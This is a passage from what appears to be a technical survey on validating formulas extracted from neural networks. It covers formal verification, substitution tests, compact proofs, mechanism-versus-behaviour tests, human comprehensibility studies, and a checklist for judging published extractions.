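| Taxiing controller compared with linear formulas | 203,000 | 4, one region per formula | 60 of 60 |
| Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072, with small changes only | 160 of 200 |

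How much a verifier can check seems to depend more on the network's number of inputs than on its number of parameters. With up to six inputs, verifiers can check a claim over all or much of the domain. For images, they usually check only small changes to one picture, and even then α,β-CROWN could not settle a fifth of the questions within the 100-second limit. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it involved changing a single pixel.

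Arjomandbigdeli and Bak approximated a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway with a set of linear formulas, each with its own region and margin of error. A verifier then had to prove that the network's output stays within the margin of the formula's output throughout the region. It succeeded in 59 of 60 cases and found a counterexample in the other. A proven margin is much more useful than an average fidelity, because the reader knows the error can't exceed it.

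Comparing two calculations is harder than checking one. If a verifier bounds the network's output and the formula's output separately, and both lie between 0 and 1, it can conclude only that their difference lies between −1 and 1, even if the two are identical. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) tracks the difference from layer to layer instead. In one test of whether networks and their pruned copies agree whenever one of the two is sufficiently confident, it certified 236 cases, compared with 200 for the ordinary method. This approach needs pairs of matching neurons, so it doesn't suit an equation from PySR. Preto and Finger's logical twins might benefit from it, since they have a variable for every neuron.

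In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to compare two runs of one network, a kind of verification they describe as much underexplored. Their program outperformed earlier methods on 817 problems, but it relies on approximation and can fail to reach an answer. Tools for comparing networks may improve now that the competition's standard query language, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), allows a query to refer to more than one network, which the previous version did not.

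### What a proof of equality leaves out

Most verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but computers round at every step, so a proof of equality can fail for the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried to verify networks as ordinary code, rounding included, and the share of problems solved fell to single-digit percentages for whole networks. Rounding also affects counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network.

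Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the competition's 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool, which the AI agent Claude Code mostly wrote over two months, had no such errors. The organisers eventually want to require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists. Yang and colleagues' solver for binarized networks already provides such proofs.

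*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) accepts an extracted formula only after proving that the formula matches both the network and the rule the network was supposed to learn. For each comparison with the rule, it reports a proof, a confirmed counterexample or an inconclusive result. Papers on extraction rarely report inconclusive results, even though they are the most likely outcome for large networks.

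### Running the network with the formula inside it

If a formula describes only one component, we can put it in the component's place and measure how much worse the network gets. The usual score compares this with the damage from removing the component:

```
loss recovered = 1 − (loss with formula − original loss) / (loss with component removed − original loss)
```

A score of 1 means that the formula does no damage, and 0 means that it is no better than removing the component. For the first layer that Tan and colleagues replaced in Qwen, the published perplexities give a score of about 0.22. (Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity.)

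A bad formula can score well if removing the component does enormous damage. For instance, if removal raises the loss by 5 and the formula raises it by 0.5, the score is 0.9, yet the model's perplexity is 65% higher than before. By contrast, removing many of Hayes and colleagues' attention heads did so little damage that replacing them successfully proved little. A paper should report all three losses, not just the score.

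Errors can also have different effects in different layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) replaced activations in a small language model with reconstructions from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The average loss recovered was over 0.9 in the first layer but 0.13 in the last, a difference that a single average over all layers would not show.

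Substituting the formula into the network tests it only on the text we run, so, like any test on a sample, it can miss errors on other text. But it also tests whether the formula gets right the part of the output that the rest of the network uses, which comparing outputs alone can't show.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

We can also measure how much we learn from an explanation of a network by using it in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time. We can prove this without understanding how they work, by running each one on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. If we know how a transformer works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate with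 less computation.

The transformers have one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths. They measured length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
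|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for combining error terms | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof works because if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out. If the explanation misses something important, the accuracy these proofs can guarantee drops sharply.

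This makes it possible to compare explanations, since a better one should guarantee a higher accuracy at the same proof length. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this in their transformers, where the guarantee was usually higher when the attention scores were closer to the simple pattern the explanation assumes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity. Extracted formulas involve the same trade-off. A truth table is exact but requires no understanding of the network, and a short formula is useful only if its error can be shown to be small.

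The main difficulty is that small errors add up. Suppose ten parts of a network each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1. If the errors are unrelated, they usually partly cancel and change the output by about 0.3 or less. A proof must cover the case where they all add in the same direction, for a total of 1.0. Gross and colleagues found that such worst cases can quickly make a guarantee useless, and they suspect there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel in practice.

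*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later applied the method to a harder problem. It studied networks trained on an algebraic task that earlier papers had explained in conflicting ways. It turned those explanations and its own into proofs, and its own gave higher guarantees with shorter proofs. Comparing proofs is a much better way to settle such a dispute than asking which explanation sounds more plausible.

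*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof, to avoid writing each one by hand. The errors are still too large to guarantee anything useful about a complete model, though the guarantee for a single feed-forward layer is not vacuous. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, and adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training reduces these interactions. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, a crosscoder trained with the penalty retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. As of mid-2026, compact proofs work for toy networks but are still a research programme for language models.

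### The same behaviour from a different mechanism

A formula can match a network's answers without describing how the network produces them. The DNF for exclusive-or and the "not both" formula, "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)", agree on all binary inputs, but only the second has parts that correspond to the hidden neurons h1 and h2. We can confirm this by forcing h2 to 0. The network then outputs 2 on (1, 1), a yes instead of a no. The "not both" formula predicts this change, because deleting "not (x1 and x2)" leaves "x1 or x2", which is true on (1, 1). The DNF has no part that corresponds to h2, so we can't use it to predict what happens when h2 is forced to 0.

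In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) argue that extracted rules often approximate the boundary between a model's decisions rather than the computation behind them. Rule extraction, in their view, therefore serves a different purpose from research on mechanisms. Their examples are NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT, a version for transformers that process images. They also cite Chris Olah's warning that a readable replacement for part of a network can predict the original outputs through its own shortcuts and then fail on unfamiliar data.

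The criticism holds for most of the rule sets in this field, but its importance depends on what the formula is for. A regulator might want to know whether a network ever approves a loan above a certain amount for an applicant without an income. The regulator can answer this with a formula that provably equals the network on every valid application, however the network works internally. Sawant and Krejčí themselves consider extracted rules especially useful where people need audits and formal reasoning. But the proof is essential, because Rudin's objection applies to any rule set that agrees with the network only most of the time.

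*NeuroRule* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find rule sets that imitate a network. It reports that short rule sets may generalise better than the network, especially on unusual data. That is a good reason to replace the network with the rules, but also a reason not to use them to audit it, because rules that do better than the network on unusual data must disagree with it there.

The mechanism matters more when someone wants to edit the network, reuse part of it or rely on it outside the tested domain. Marra and colleagues give an extreme example in which a network is given three images of digits and trained only to label them so that the first two labels add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule perfectly by labeling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. The network would then pass a check of the rule without being able to recognize digits. MechBench found a similar problem in science,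 where agents often stated a correct law without the right mechanism.

Testing a mechanism requires interventions like the one on h2. The MechaRule method, from *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026), finds candidate rules from a language model's behaviour. It then looks for neurons that correspond to each rule and switches them off to see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

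Interventions usually cover only the inputs someone tried, but two recent methods add proofs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits that provably behave like the network over a continuous range of inputs. It can only handle networks that α,β-CROWN can handle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether an attention mechanism found on one input persists for all nearby inputs. Its bounds loosen as the number of dimensions grows, and the gap reached 30 percentage points in one layer of GPT-2.

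### Whether people can use the formula

None of these tests involves a reader. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), an essay on AI-generated science, points out that people may not be able to follow a proof that a machine can check. It also suggests that certification can reduce understanding, because people have less reason to examine a claim that a machine has already verified.

Researchers often use a formula's length as a substitute for its readability, and several controlled studies have tested whether this is reasonable. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave 51 students questions about credit decisions. The students saw the same kind of model as a table, a tree, a list of ordinary rules or a list of rules based on weighted sums. They answered more accurately, quickly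 and confidently with tables than with the other formats. Larger models were harder to use. But a table often repeats conditions that a rule list can leave out, so the format with the fewest symbols isn't always the easiest to read.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how different kinds of complexity in a set of rules affect the people using it. Hundreds of online participants read rules about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. They had to work out the rules' answer for a given case, check a proposed answer, or decide whether a change to the case would alter the answer. Longer rule sets slowed people down. New intermediate concepts, such as a named combination of symptoms that later rules referred to, slowed them down more, while repeated conditions had less effect.

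In the study, people were slower when a concept had its own definition than when its conditions appeared directly in the rules. This counts against naming repeated parts, one of the main ways to shorten a formula. However, the rule sets were small. For the parity of 16 inputs, readers would prefer 15 named definitions to the fully expanded formula.

People who can read a formula correctly may still not notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow its advice when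 it was good.

Surprisingly, when the model made a large mistake about an apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting it than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers attribute this to information overload, since reading the weights apparently distracted people from how odd the apartment was. Pointing out the unusual features reduced the problem, so a warning about unusual inputs may prevent more errors than a readable formula.

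Logical formulas can be even harder to check. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic (for System Validation)*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would keep a game-playing agent safe and let it complete its task. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Translating the formulas into words or drawing them as trees didn't solve the problem. People tended to approve rules whether or not they were valid, and those with experience of formal methods were often overconfident. The rules concerned the timing of events, which may be harder to follow than an ordinary if-then list. Still, the study is strong evidence against assuming an expert can audit a formula just by reading it.

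For *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) collected about 3,000 judgements of which of two rules was more plausible. They found no strong preference for shorter rules and, in some subject areas, a weak preference for longer ones. One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more likely than a general one, even though adding detail can never make a description more likely.

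This result is compatible with the earlier ones because Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rule people believed, while Lage and colleagues asked what people could do with the rules. For an audit, being able to use a rule matters much more than believing it. If extra conditions make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate, its plausibility is a poor guide to its quality.

In most of these studies, the formula was the model itself, so it was faithful by definition. To test an extracted formula, researchers should ask people to predict what the *network* will do on new inputs, giving one group the formula and another only examples of the network's answers. The inputs should include some where the formula and the network disagree. Otherwise, people who trust the formula blindly will do as well as people who understand its limits.

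### Teaching people without a formula

People can also learn from a network without reading a formula. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked for directions in the network's activations that distinguish the lines of play it selects from the ones it rejects. They kept the directions that didn't appear to be common in human games and that another network could learn from examples.

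Each direction was then used to make a set of chess puzzles. Four grandmasters solved some of the puzzles and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four then did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement could have come from practice or from differences between the puzzles.

MIT Technology Review discussed this work in November 2026, in an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. According to Newsroom America's summary of the excerpt, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the grandmasters' comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the moves, but it is hard to judge how completely. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a skill they couldn't explain to their colleagues. The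 physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". He hopes that other tools, perhaps also based on AI, will break such solutions into manageable parts.

Teaching a concept by example avoids the problem of length because nobody has to write the concept down. But it loses most of the uses of a formula, since a solver can't check a grandmaster's intuition and an engineer can't edit it. Researchers can still measure fidelity, at least in chess, by how often the grandmaster chooses AlphaZero's move in a new position.

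### A checklist for a published extraction

1. Find out which inputs the fidelity figure covers. If they are all binary or all come from the training distribution, the figure doesn't apply to anything else.
2. Check that the final test used fresh inputs. If there were no disagreements, divide 3 by the number of inputs to get the highest plausible error rate.
3. Compare the result with a trivial alternative, such as always giving the commonest answer or removing the component.
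4. If the paper calls the formula exact, look for the domain, any rounding of the weights, and a proof that a separate program can check.
5. Count everything the reader needs, including the definitions of named parts and any tables of fitted numbers.
6. If the paper claims to describe a mechanism, look for an intervention whose result the formula predicted in advance.
7. Look for evidence that people who had the formula predicted the network's behaviour, or caught its mistakes, better than people who didn't.
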